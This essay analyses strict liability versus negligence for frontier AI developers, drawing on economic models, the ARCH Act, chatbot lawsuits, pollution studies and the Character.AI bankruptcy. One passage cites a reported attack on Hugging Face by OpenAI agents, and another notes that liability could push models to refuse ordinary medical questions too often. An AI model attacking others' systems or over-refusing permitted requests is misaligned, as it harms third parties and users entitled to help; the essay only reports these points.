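Ramakrishnan applies the argument about ignorance to frontier AI. He argues that a test report can hurt the developer that commissioned it by helping a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm, and by showing that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars have these worries too, but regulators push them to test anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers have more reason to avoid testing because they have no comparable regulator. He thinks it unwise to expect them to be much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he does not assume that they care only about money.

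Strict liability partly eases the worry that a developer's knowledge of a danger will be used against it in court. A plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, so they do not need a memo showing that the engineers knew. Evidence of bad conduct would still allow punitive damages and could lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would weaken deterrence too much.

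Strict liability makes the worry about causation worse. The plaintiff's case depends almost entirely on proving that the model caused the harm, so a developer has more to lose from any record that provides that proof.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can log how people use the model, and those logs may show who carried out a cyberattack and with which model. If it publishes the weights, attackers can run the model on their own machines and leave no such record.

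Strict liability can favor a more dangerous release if that release also makes it harder for victims to prove their case. Suppose that keeping a model on the developer's servers carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack, and that the server logs would let victims prove their case 80% of the time. The developer's expected damages are $80 million. Publishing the weights doubles the chance of an attack to 2%, but without logs victims succeed only 20% of the time, so expected damages fall to $40 million. Under negligence, a developer that kept the model on its servers and took reasonable care would owe nothing, while publishing the weights might count as careless and expose it to the $40 million in expected damages.

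The ARCH Act would make developers liable for published weights for five years, but victims would still have to show which model the attacker used. Logs could help them show this, so the developer of a closed model has a motive to keep fewer of them.

The example does not show that negligence is better overall. Its result depends on a large gap between what victims can prove in the two cases, and on courts being willing to call publication careless. If publishing the weights made an attack five times as likely instead of twice, expected damages would be $100 million, and under strict liability the developer would do better to keep the model closed.

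### Extra damages for failing to look

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay for failing to look for risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages on top of compensation if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It could also owe them for failing to hire competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. He also proposes penalties for a developer that omitted a safety measure a comparable company was using, if the measure would plausibly have prevented the harm.

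In the example with the incomplete fix, untested release cost the developer $30 million and testing cost $41 million. If developers that had not tested owed 50% more, untested release would cost $45 million, and the developer would test. The surcharge would not need to be enormous, but its size would depend on how much a test report helps plaintiffs, which legislators would have to guess in advance.

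A surcharge would also require a court to decide whether the developer had looked hard enough, which means deciding what tests a reasonable company would have run. Strict liability was meant to avoid such questions. A developer whose model nobody could link to the attack would pay neither the damages nor the surcharge. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes of this kind could fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant.

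*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) proposes liability rules that would require companies to rigorously investigate widespread harms they may be causing but have chosen not to learn about. Regulation can also encourage this kind of ignorance. Wagner (2004) observes that existing laws often do not require companies to assess the harm they might do, and subject them to more regulation if they find some. When the stakes are high, she writes, companies also spend money on discrediting public research. A testing mandate avoids encouraging ignorance only if it requires companies to run the tests as well as report the results.

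### Testing claims in the chatbot lawsuits

Some early lawsuits over chatbots allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan's account, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day, which compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Several later suits make similar allegations, and one also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

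OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with state-of-the-art tests related to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It cited its published safety scorecard as evidence. The case is still at an early stage, and no court has decided which account is right.

The dispute gives some support to both sides of the argument about incentives. The plaintiffs cite a shortage of testing against OpenAI, so skipping tests did not keep the subject out of court. OpenAI cites the tests it ran in its defense. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a claim about a model's dangerous behavior by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

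But testing helps OpenAI in this way because reasonable care is a defense to negligence. It would not be a defense under the ARCH Act. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documenting safety work reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce an operator's exposure. This argument also relies mainly on courts asking whether a company behaved reasonably. Strict liability would remove much of the benefit of keeping records, but plaintiffs could still use them against the developer.

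Negligence suits may also reveal more information. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has a reason to investigate the company's decisions, and the resulting bad publicity can hurt the company more than the damages. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies to that effect and evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. He expects some of this investigation to continue even if plaintiffs no longer have to prove fault, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can still increase an award.

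None of these suits shows that the threat of liability led a developer to test its models. OpenAI released GPT-4o before the Raine family sued, and the disputed tests concern vulnerable users rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

### Evidence from toxic spills

The best field evidence comes from pollution. American states have their own versions of Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste. Some states held polluters strictly liable while others required proof of negligence, and many switched to strict liability over time. The economists Anna Alberini and David Austin used these differences to compare spills under the two rules.

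*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Austin and Alberini, 1998) related the frequency of spills of selected industrial chemicals to each state's liability rule and amount of manufacturing. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) tracked each state's total unintended releases from 1987 to 1995. In a later version, Austin and Alberini (2001) found that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases, as did Alberini and Austin (2002) in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

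The finding that strict liability reduced spills depends on a statistical correction, because states did not choose their rules at random. A state might adopt strict liability because it had many spills, and a simple comparison could then make the rule look harmful. *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon* (Alberini and Austin, 1997) had examined why states switched, using data on their industry, environmental programs, wealth, education and politics. The later study found the reduction only when it treated the choice of rule and the number of spills as influencing each other. That is a sensible approach, but the result is only as reliable as the model of why states switched.

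The effect also varied with firm size. Austin and Alberini suggest that small firms, whose limited assets partly sheltered them from liability, may have specialized in risky work.

These studies measure accidents rather than testing, so they support the first step of the economic argument, that companies take more care when they have to pay, but do not show that companies investigate unknown dangers. Wagner's evidence on that point, also from the chemical industry, is much less encouraging. Both findings can be right, because a spill is visible and investigators can usually trace it to a particular plant, whereas a cancer that appears twenty years later may have many possible causes. By the same logic, liability should give developers a stronger reason to test whether an agent will break into other companies' computers than to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Both sides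 may have logs of a break-in, but a pathogen could appear months later with no sign of which model its maker used.

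## Whether strict liability restrains development and release

A developer that tests its model and installs every safeguard it knows of may still have a dangerous model. Advocates of strict liability expect the prospect of paying damages to make the developer delay, restrict or cancel the release. Critics expect strict liability to hold back useful models too.

### The truck driver's long way round

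Economists distinguish care level (how carefully someone does something) from activity level (how much they do it, if at all). Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is a bit prettier. Even if the driver drives perfectly, the extra miles put pedestrians at risk.

Suppose the extra miles cause an average of $3 in injuries per trip, and the view is worth $1 to the driver. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for those injuries and so takes the long route. Under strict liability, the driver expects to pay $3 for a view worth $1 and so takes the short route. Economists such as Shavell conclude that only strict liability makes people count the harm to others when they decide whether to do something at all.

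A developer's activity-level choices include whether to train a model, when to release it and how widely. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and expects to earn $200 million from a release that still carries $500 million in expected harm. It releases the model if reasonable care is a complete defense, but under strict liability it expects to lose $300 million and holds the model back.

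A developer facing strict liability could look for a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) counts this as a main advantage of strict liability over negligence.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, also bases the case for strict liability on residual risk, and cites the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack is a poor example of residual risk because a plaintiff could probably argue that OpenAI was negligent. By Porcaro's account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible.

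### Whether a release can itself be negligent

Weil develops the argument about residual risk in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Weil again assumes that a negligence court will examine precautions and accept the developer's decision to release. But some failures come from emergent model behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. In those cases, a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, so it finds no fault and the developer pays nothing for the risk.

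Ramakrishnan thinks this gets the law wrong. Releasing a model despite a large residual risk could count as too much activity, or as too little care in the business of releasing models. He finds the second description more natural, but argues that a court can find the release itself negligent under either one.

He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case about a diet drug. The court described a drug company's duty of care as a continuum, from warning about a danger to keeping the drug off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case in which a ball flew out of a cricket ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid, one of the judges, wrote that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there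 at all.

These cases support Ramakrishnan's doctrinal point that negligence can extend to the decision to go ahead, but they don't go as far as strict liability would. A model that helps millions of people would hardly meet the Pennsylvania test, which requires that the product be too harmful for anyone to use and that the company knew or should have known of the danger. The cricket club won its case because the judges thought the chance of hitting someone was too small. A developer could make the same argument about a very unlikely catastrophe, although a court would also consider how much worse the harm could be.

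Judges sometimes dismiss claims that merely making a product was negligent. Ramakrishnan doubts that many would do so if a model had encouraged a child to commit suicide or stolen a stranger's property, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has no similar tolerance for releasing a model that might do such things. He also doesn't expect jurors to sympathize with the developer. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, without considering the economists' distinction between care and activity. A developer that argued it could not reduce the danger might even provoke punitive damages.

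That seems plausible for a shocking case with an obvious victim. But the developer must decide whether to release the model long before any jury meets. In the example with $200 million in earnings and $500 million in expected harm, it would hold the model back only if it expected to lose more than 40% of the resulting suits. A developer with good lawyers and extensive records of its safety work might expect to lose fewer. Under strict liability, it could not win a suit by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

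### Misuse and changes made by others

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability would restrain developers too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner who uses it learns to break into databases and then empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would owe the victim the stolen money because its model taught programming well. He thinks nearly all courts would reject that result.

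In another of his examples, a developer gives a university a copy of its newest model. The university carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would let the patient sue the university, but not the developer unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Otherwise developers might stop sharing models for such purposes.

He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for a system that only drives cars, because they can be misused and altered in many more ways. That also makes the risk hard to insure. American courts have relied on similar concerns about insurance to protect makers of sound parts from liability when another manufacturer builds those parts into a defective product.

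The ARCH Act would normally exclude both the stolen wallet and the single misdiagnosis because the harm is too small. But the bill adds up deaths over twelve months, so a widely used diagnostic model could reach the threshold of 100. Since the bill exempts universities, the developer would then owe the whole sum under the bill, and the families could sue the university only under other law. The developer might respond by supervising how universities retrain its models or by no longer supplying them, and nothing in the bill favors supervision over withdrawal.

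Legislators could limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen. The ability to send e-mail quickly would not qualify, even if someone used it to spread malware. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line for capabilities between these extremes. One model can attack a power grid on its own, another can find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third can find flaws only in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, so a court would be weighing risk much as it does under negligence. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by setting a threshold for the harm instead of listing capabilities. But it also makes developers liable for catastrophes that arise from a generally useful ability.

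Security tools are the hardest case for that approach. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Criminals use it to do $1 billion in damage, while hospitals and banks use it to fix their systems and avoid $5 billion. Publishing the model was worthwhile, but a strictly liable developer would owe the $1 billion and collect nothing for the $5 billion. Ramakrishnan expects such cases to become more common as powerful models spread and attackers can get them elsewhere. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

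### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Economists call the $5 billion in that example an external benefit, because it goes to people who do not pay the developer for it. A company that pays for all the harm its products do, but is paid for only part of the good they do, will hold back some products that would have done more good than harm.

In the earlier example, the developer expected to earn $200 million and cause $500 million in harm. Suppose the model would also bring other people $600 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Releasing it would then produce a net gain to society of $300 million. A strictly liable developer would still expect to lose $300 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a court that counted all the benefits would find the release reasonable, so the developer would release it.

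Ramakrishnan also worries about smaller decisions, such as how freely a developer lets its model answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm may make its model refuse far too often. It may also prefer selling to businesses over running a public chatbot, since some members of the public will be in poor mental health.

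Weil replies that the government should reward the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave developers liable for the harm. A $600 million subsidy would be enough to get the developer in the example to release its model. Shavell also recommends combining strict liability with subsidies. Weil argues that excusing developers from paying for part of the harm is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one. He would accept it only if liability reduced the benefits of AI by more than it reduced the risks, and the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits. Where developers can make models much safer without making them much less useful, he expects liability mostly to push them to do so.

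Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy for releasing a model does not reduce the developer's incentive to block risky answers. However large the subsidy, blocking them would still save the developer money on damages. To offset that incentive, the government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, which he considers unlikely and very hard to administer.

He is probably right about everyday questions on medicine or code. The objection is weaker for the worst disasters, because a chatbot can refuse to help with nerve agents and still be useful to almost everyone. It is strong again where the dangerous skill is also the valuable one, as in finding security flaws.

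Negligence handles these cases better only if courts can tell them apart. Ramakrishnan expects juries to punish reckless releases and wants judges to protect useful ones by dismissing weak claims early. Both could happen, but a developer would have to guess how a court would later classify its model, often before anyone knew how people would use it.

### Liability and innovation

The AI policy writer Dean Ball makes a broader objection in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, warning that tort liability could bring the industry's growth to a dramatic halt. He observes that many successful American technologies, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell towers, had some protection from lawsuits. Software companies have mostly protected themselves through the contracts their users accept. Ball would rather let developers and their business customers divide the risk by contract,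 perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms.

A contract could settle who pays when a university retrains a model badly. It is less help to a stranger whose computer is attacked, because the stranger never signed it. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for such people, but accepts that this would not work for something like an accidental pandemic. Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent disasters on that scale, since managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If that is right, the ARCH Act's high threshold would spare ordinary products but leave the bill relying on liability for the disasters it does least to prevent.

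Ball's list of protected technologies does not show that protection caused their success, and systematic studies of liability's effect have had conflicting results. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research relative to their size. A 2017 study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that companies patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. One explanation is that liability raises demand for safer products.

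The clearest evidence of harm to innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after serious problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had plenty of money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Companies that sold such materials grew afraid of the whole implant business, and many stopped supplying it.

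Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used this shock to measure the effect of liability. They took all granted medical device patents that companies had applied for between 1985 and 1995, and identified implant technologies from the patent text. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the product failures themselves could have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of other medical devices. American firms also cut back relative to foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. That makes falling demand for implants a less likely explanation.

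Innovation in polymers did not decline, even at DuPont. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so they could leave that market and keep selling in others. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

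They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many industries, and some of its customers are startups that could not pay for a disaster. Strict liability could lead it to stop serving small biotechnology companies while still selling to everyone else. Its own research might barely slow while its customers' research suffered. But DuPont sold an ordinary material and had not designed the implants. A frontier developer has much more control over what its product can do, so it has more options than leaving the market.

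Ordinary lawsuits against manufacturers seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a major suit was active, the firms it targeted were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Their rivals in that category also slowed down, but by less. The effect did not spread to other categories, patenting did not fall, and new applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices released during or after a suit were safer than earlier ones.

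These suits lasted about seven years on average, though, and several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time. None of the studies compares strict liability with negligence. They show that suing a supplier with little control over the product can be very costly, and that suing the manufacturer can make products safer with only a temporary slowdown.

### When coming second costs more than paying damages

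The earlier examples left out competitors. Suppose a developer could make its model safer by delaying release three months. The delay would cut its expected damages by $100 million, but would add one percentage point to the chance that a rival takes a market worth $50 billion to the developer. That added risk has an expected cost of $500 million, so the developer releases immediately even though it is strictly liable. It would wait if the delay cut expected damages by $1 billion.

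Trout thinks the scale of the competition distorts the AI industry's decisions. Investors expect the market to be enormous. The heads of the leading companies appear to believe that whoever builds human-level AI first may shape the future of humanity, and they act on this belief whether or not it is correct.

Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail either because it earns too little or because an accident leaves it with damages it cannot pay. A firm that mainly fears an accident may take more care than is efficient, but one that mainly fears low profits takes too little, because spending on safety makes it more likely to fail. Trout expects low profits to be the main fear for many AI startups, since investors may leave a startup that falls behind.

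Higher damages may not deter a startup that could fail if it delays a release. Suppose a delay would give it a 20% chance of failing, while an immediate release carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe whose damages would bankrupt it. Either outcome would end the company, so it takes the smaller risk. Doubling the damages would not change that choice, because the original damages would already bankrupt it. Google and Meta are likely to respond more to the threat of damages because they have large established businesses to lose.

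Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where safety spending brings in no customers. Trout points out that competition does push AI developers to fix everyday errors, because a company that stopped its model from inventing facts would win business. Preventing a rare catastrophe gives them no comparable advantage. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their dangerous capability tests or ran them only after release as evidence that they neglect it. OpenAI also disbanded the team it had set up to keep future superhuman systems under control. All this happened without a strict liability law, so it shows that competition among developers outweighed weak liability, but not whether it would outweigh a stronger rule.

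A law that covered every developer might ease competitive pressure, because a company that slowed down could expect its rivals to have reason to slow down too. It would do less to ease pressure from rivals abroad. Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve the problem of international competition, and that a treaty requiring the United States and China to enforce each other's judgments may not be feasible.

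Weil also identifies a harm from racing for which courts could not hold the responsible company liable. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures people. The victims might sue OpenAI, but they could not plausibly hold Meta liable for speeding up the race. Weil therefore thinks some direct regulation of open models may be necessary, and that antitrust exemptions might help developers agree to slow down.

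## Developers that cannot pay for the harm

Strict liability makes a developer weigh the harm it might cause, but only up to the amount it could pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 in harm. That person can lose at most $30,000, and so has no more reason to prevent this accident than one that does $30,000 in harm. A company worth billions is in the same position if it could cause a disaster that does more harm than the company is worth.

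In the standard accident model, a strictly liable company minimizes x + p(x)H, the cost of its precautions plus the damages it expects to pay. If its assets, A, are smaller than the harm, H, an accident costs it only A, and the sum becomes

x + p(x)A

The size of the harm, H, no longer appears in the company's calculation, so a disaster ten times as large would not lead it to spend more on safety. Shavell adds that the company will also do too much of the dangerous activity. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it considers only the $100 million it could lose.

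### A $200 billion disaster and a $5 billion company

Ramakrishnan describes an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The expected costs in the last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
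|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is by far the cheapest for society. This saves the company $145 million but leaves the public with $1.8 billion more in expected harm.

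A richer company would be more careful. Moving from the basic to the advanced regime costs another $40 million and cuts the chance of losing everything by half a percentage point, so it is worthwhile only to a company with more than $8 billion. The comprehensive regime is worthwhile only to one with more than $37.5 billion.

### Whether negligence does better

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a company that cannot pay for the harm a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Precautions make a disaster less likely under either rule, but under negligence a company that takes enough of them also avoids liability if the disaster happens.

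Suppose courts require the advanced regime. The company can comply for $50 million and owe nothing, or stay with the basic regime at an expected cost of $60 million, so it complies. Any company with more than $4 billion would do the same, whereas under strict liability only a company with more than $8 billion would choose the advanced regime. If courts instead require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the company stays with the basic regime and risks liability. Only a company with more than $30 billion would comply, which is not far below the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability.

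Ramakrishnan's claim therefore holds for this company only if courts require something that costs it less than going bankrupt. The comprehensive regime is the best standard for society, but if a court required it, this company would choose the basic regime instead. A lower standard would make this company safer. However, a company that could pay for the whole disaster would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability. If the law required only the advanced regime, that company could stop there, and it would be five times as likely to cause the disaster.

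The company must also guess what a court will demand. If it is sure to lose with the basic regime, the advanced one is worth buying only if it has at least a 60% chance of satisfying the court. A 60% chance may be optimistic after a $200 billion disaster that another $150 million of safety spending would probably have prevented. Ramakrishnan accepts that the incentive depends on how closely courts' judgments follow the reductions in risk. He also thinks negligence gives a company's lawyers more influence, because a general counsel can tell management that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. The general counsel could not make that argument under strict liability.

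MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds the opposite ranking when care costs money, with a judgment-proof company taking more care under strict liability than under negligence. Shavell's model instead treats care as effort that uses no cash. Care can be higher in models where it costs money partly because a company cannot lose in an accident what it has already spent on safety. van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, had objected to an earlier result of this kind, pointing out that a company run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it where victims could claim it. For rare disasters, the effect of safety spending on how much the company can lose hardly matters. In Ramakrishnan's example, it lowers the company's expected cost from $60 million to $59.9 million with the basic regime, and from $205 million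 to $204.8 million with the comprehensive one.

Negligence does leave the victims with nothing if the company complied. Under strict liability they would share its $5 billion, or 2.5 cents for each dollar of harm. Losing that compensation matters little compared with halving the chance of the disaster. Strict liability usually has the advantage of making a developer consider holding a dangerous model back, but this advantage also shrinks when the developer cannot pay for the harm. The $5 billion company would release any model that earned it more than $60 million, even though the expected cost to society is about $2 billion.

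### When a company has nothing left to lose

Strict liability gives a company no reason to prefer a smaller disaster over a larger one if either would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might improve the developer's chances with a jury, and even a small improvement matters a lot when losing would bankrupt the company.

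A company close to failure may even seek out risk. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and owes its lenders $6 billion. A careful release would certainly earn it $500 million, which would all go to the lenders. A rushed release has a 10% chance of earning $4 billion and otherwise earns nothing. The rushed release earns less on average, but only it could leave the owners with anything. If it earned nothing, any damages it caused would come out of assets that would otherwise go to the lenders.

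Finance researchers call this risk-shifting, and they disagree about how often it happens. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) cites studies that found it and others that did not. One reason a struggling company might hold back is that bankruptcy costs its owners the profits they expected to make later, as Trout explains, as well as the company's current assets. If the owners of Ramakrishnan's $5 billion company also expected future profits worth $40 billion today, they would have $45 billion at stake and would choose the comprehensive regime.

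### What today's developers could pay

By that measure, the owners of the leading developers have a lot to lose. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. In mid-2025, Trout had put its value at about $60 billion and thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt it unless its investors put in more money. He chose $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company.

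But a court cannot collect a company's market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The shares belong to investors, who ordinarily owe nothing for the company's debts beyond what they paid in. The company could sell new shares to raise money for victims, but only just after the disaster, when buyers might doubt that it had a future. Even without a disaster, the share price can move a lot. Thomas Terrats (December 2026), in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week. By December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The difference between those two prices amounts to more than $600 billion in company value.

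A court can seize a developer's cash, buildings, computer chips and money owed by customers to compensate victims. Investors bought about $81 billion in shares in Anthropic's offering, and whatever part of that went to the company is available to victims until the company spends it. Trout notes that AI startups mostly own things that are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, such as algorithms, a brand and their employees' knowledge. Employees can take that knowledge to a competitor, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

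OpenAI is in a weaker position because it is losing money quickly. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). It therefore depends on investors to keep going. Trout doubted that anyone could predict whether they would rescue it after a large judgment or try to get their money out.

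Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are much better able to pay. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, along with large profits, and Trout thought it extremely unlikely that any of them would be unable to pay a $20 billion liability. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two disasters to illustrate the limits of what they could pay. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion in damage, which Alphabet could probably pay for. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, which is more than any company could pay.

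Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people's motives, but for the richest developers it is consistent with Ramakrishnan's example, in which a company with more than $37.5 billion at stake already chooses the comprehensive regime. Inability to pay is a more serious problem for smaller developers, and for disasters that cause much more than $200 billion in harm.

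### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). The timing does not show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

Character.AI (December 2026) announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3% of what investors once thought the company was worth. Some of its assets were also hard to sell. TechSpot (November 2026) reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that 42 state attorneys general objected to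 selling users' conversations. The company says the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

A bankruptcy filing ordinarily stops lawsuits against the company and turns the people suing it into creditors. The buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of earlier claims, so the service can continue while the claims stay with the bankrupt company. A family with an open case would then share the sale money and the company's other assets with the other creditors, generally after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. A single wrongful death verdict can exceed $32 million.

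Bankruptcy sometimes leaves victims with more than this. Johns-Manville, which made asbestos products, sought bankruptcy protection from injury claims while still solvent and profitable. Calhoun and Hiller (1988) argue in *Social Problems* that its reorganization was not a travesty of justice, because such a large company can delay and sometimes escape liability but may also be able to compensate people who fall ill decades later. A developer whose business survived a disaster might likewise pay victims out of later profits, but Character.AI sold its business for too little to make that likely.

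### How companies arrange to be unable to pay

Companies can also choose how much they have to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large manufacturer, handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. Austin and Alberini recount that the company was worth $32 by then, so it never paid the fine.

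Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behavior across the American economy. They reasoned that a large company would most want to move dangerous work elsewhere when the damages would be large and arrive many years later, as with cancer among workers. They used a regression to analyze the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed, and linked the new rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found that where companies faced suits over workers' exposure to hazardous materials, they kept less of the production chain in-house and small firms did more of the work.

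This evidence is indirect, since small firms can enter an industry for many reasons. Austin and Alberini, who studied toxic spills, report that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow under strict liability, even if those firms took on riskier work.

Oil shipping is another example. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in US waters. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned one ship, and a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period preceded the law, so the law cannot explain the whole increase.

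Akey and Appel have the strongest evidence, because they could compare similar plants before and after a legal change that the companies did not choose. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution. The decision protected parents in regions where appeals courts had held them liable fairly broadly, and changed little in regions where courts already used a narrow rule.

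Akey and Appel studied the plants of 6,953 parent companies, comparing plants with the same parent and plants releasing the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution onto the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, as Shavell's model predicts.

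An increase of 5% to 9% is moderate, and these companies still faced environmental regulation. A frontier developer would also find it harder to avoid liability by operating through a tiny company, because training a leading model takes billions of dollars. But it could rent its chips and data centers from a separate company, leaving victims little to seize. A parent company could also put its AI research in a subsidiary. The ARCH Act covers only companies that have carried out a very large training run, so a parent that left all the training to its subsidiary might argue that the bill did not cover it. Akey and Appel's results suggest that legislators should close that gap by naming the parent explicitly.

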